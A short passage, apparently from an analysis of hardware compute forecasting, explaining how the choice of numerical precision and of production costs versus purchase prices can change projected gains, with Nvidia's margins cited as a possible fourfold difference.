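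That also changes how much the choice of metric can affect future scores. For forecasts made around 2020, precision was the main source of disagreement, and the choice of precision changed Cannell's gain from 2.7-fold to 11-fold. In a forecast that starts with 4-bit chips, precision can be halved at most twice more. The choice between production costs and purchase prices may matter more, because Nvidia's margins could make forecasts of the two differ fourfold even if the technology is the same.
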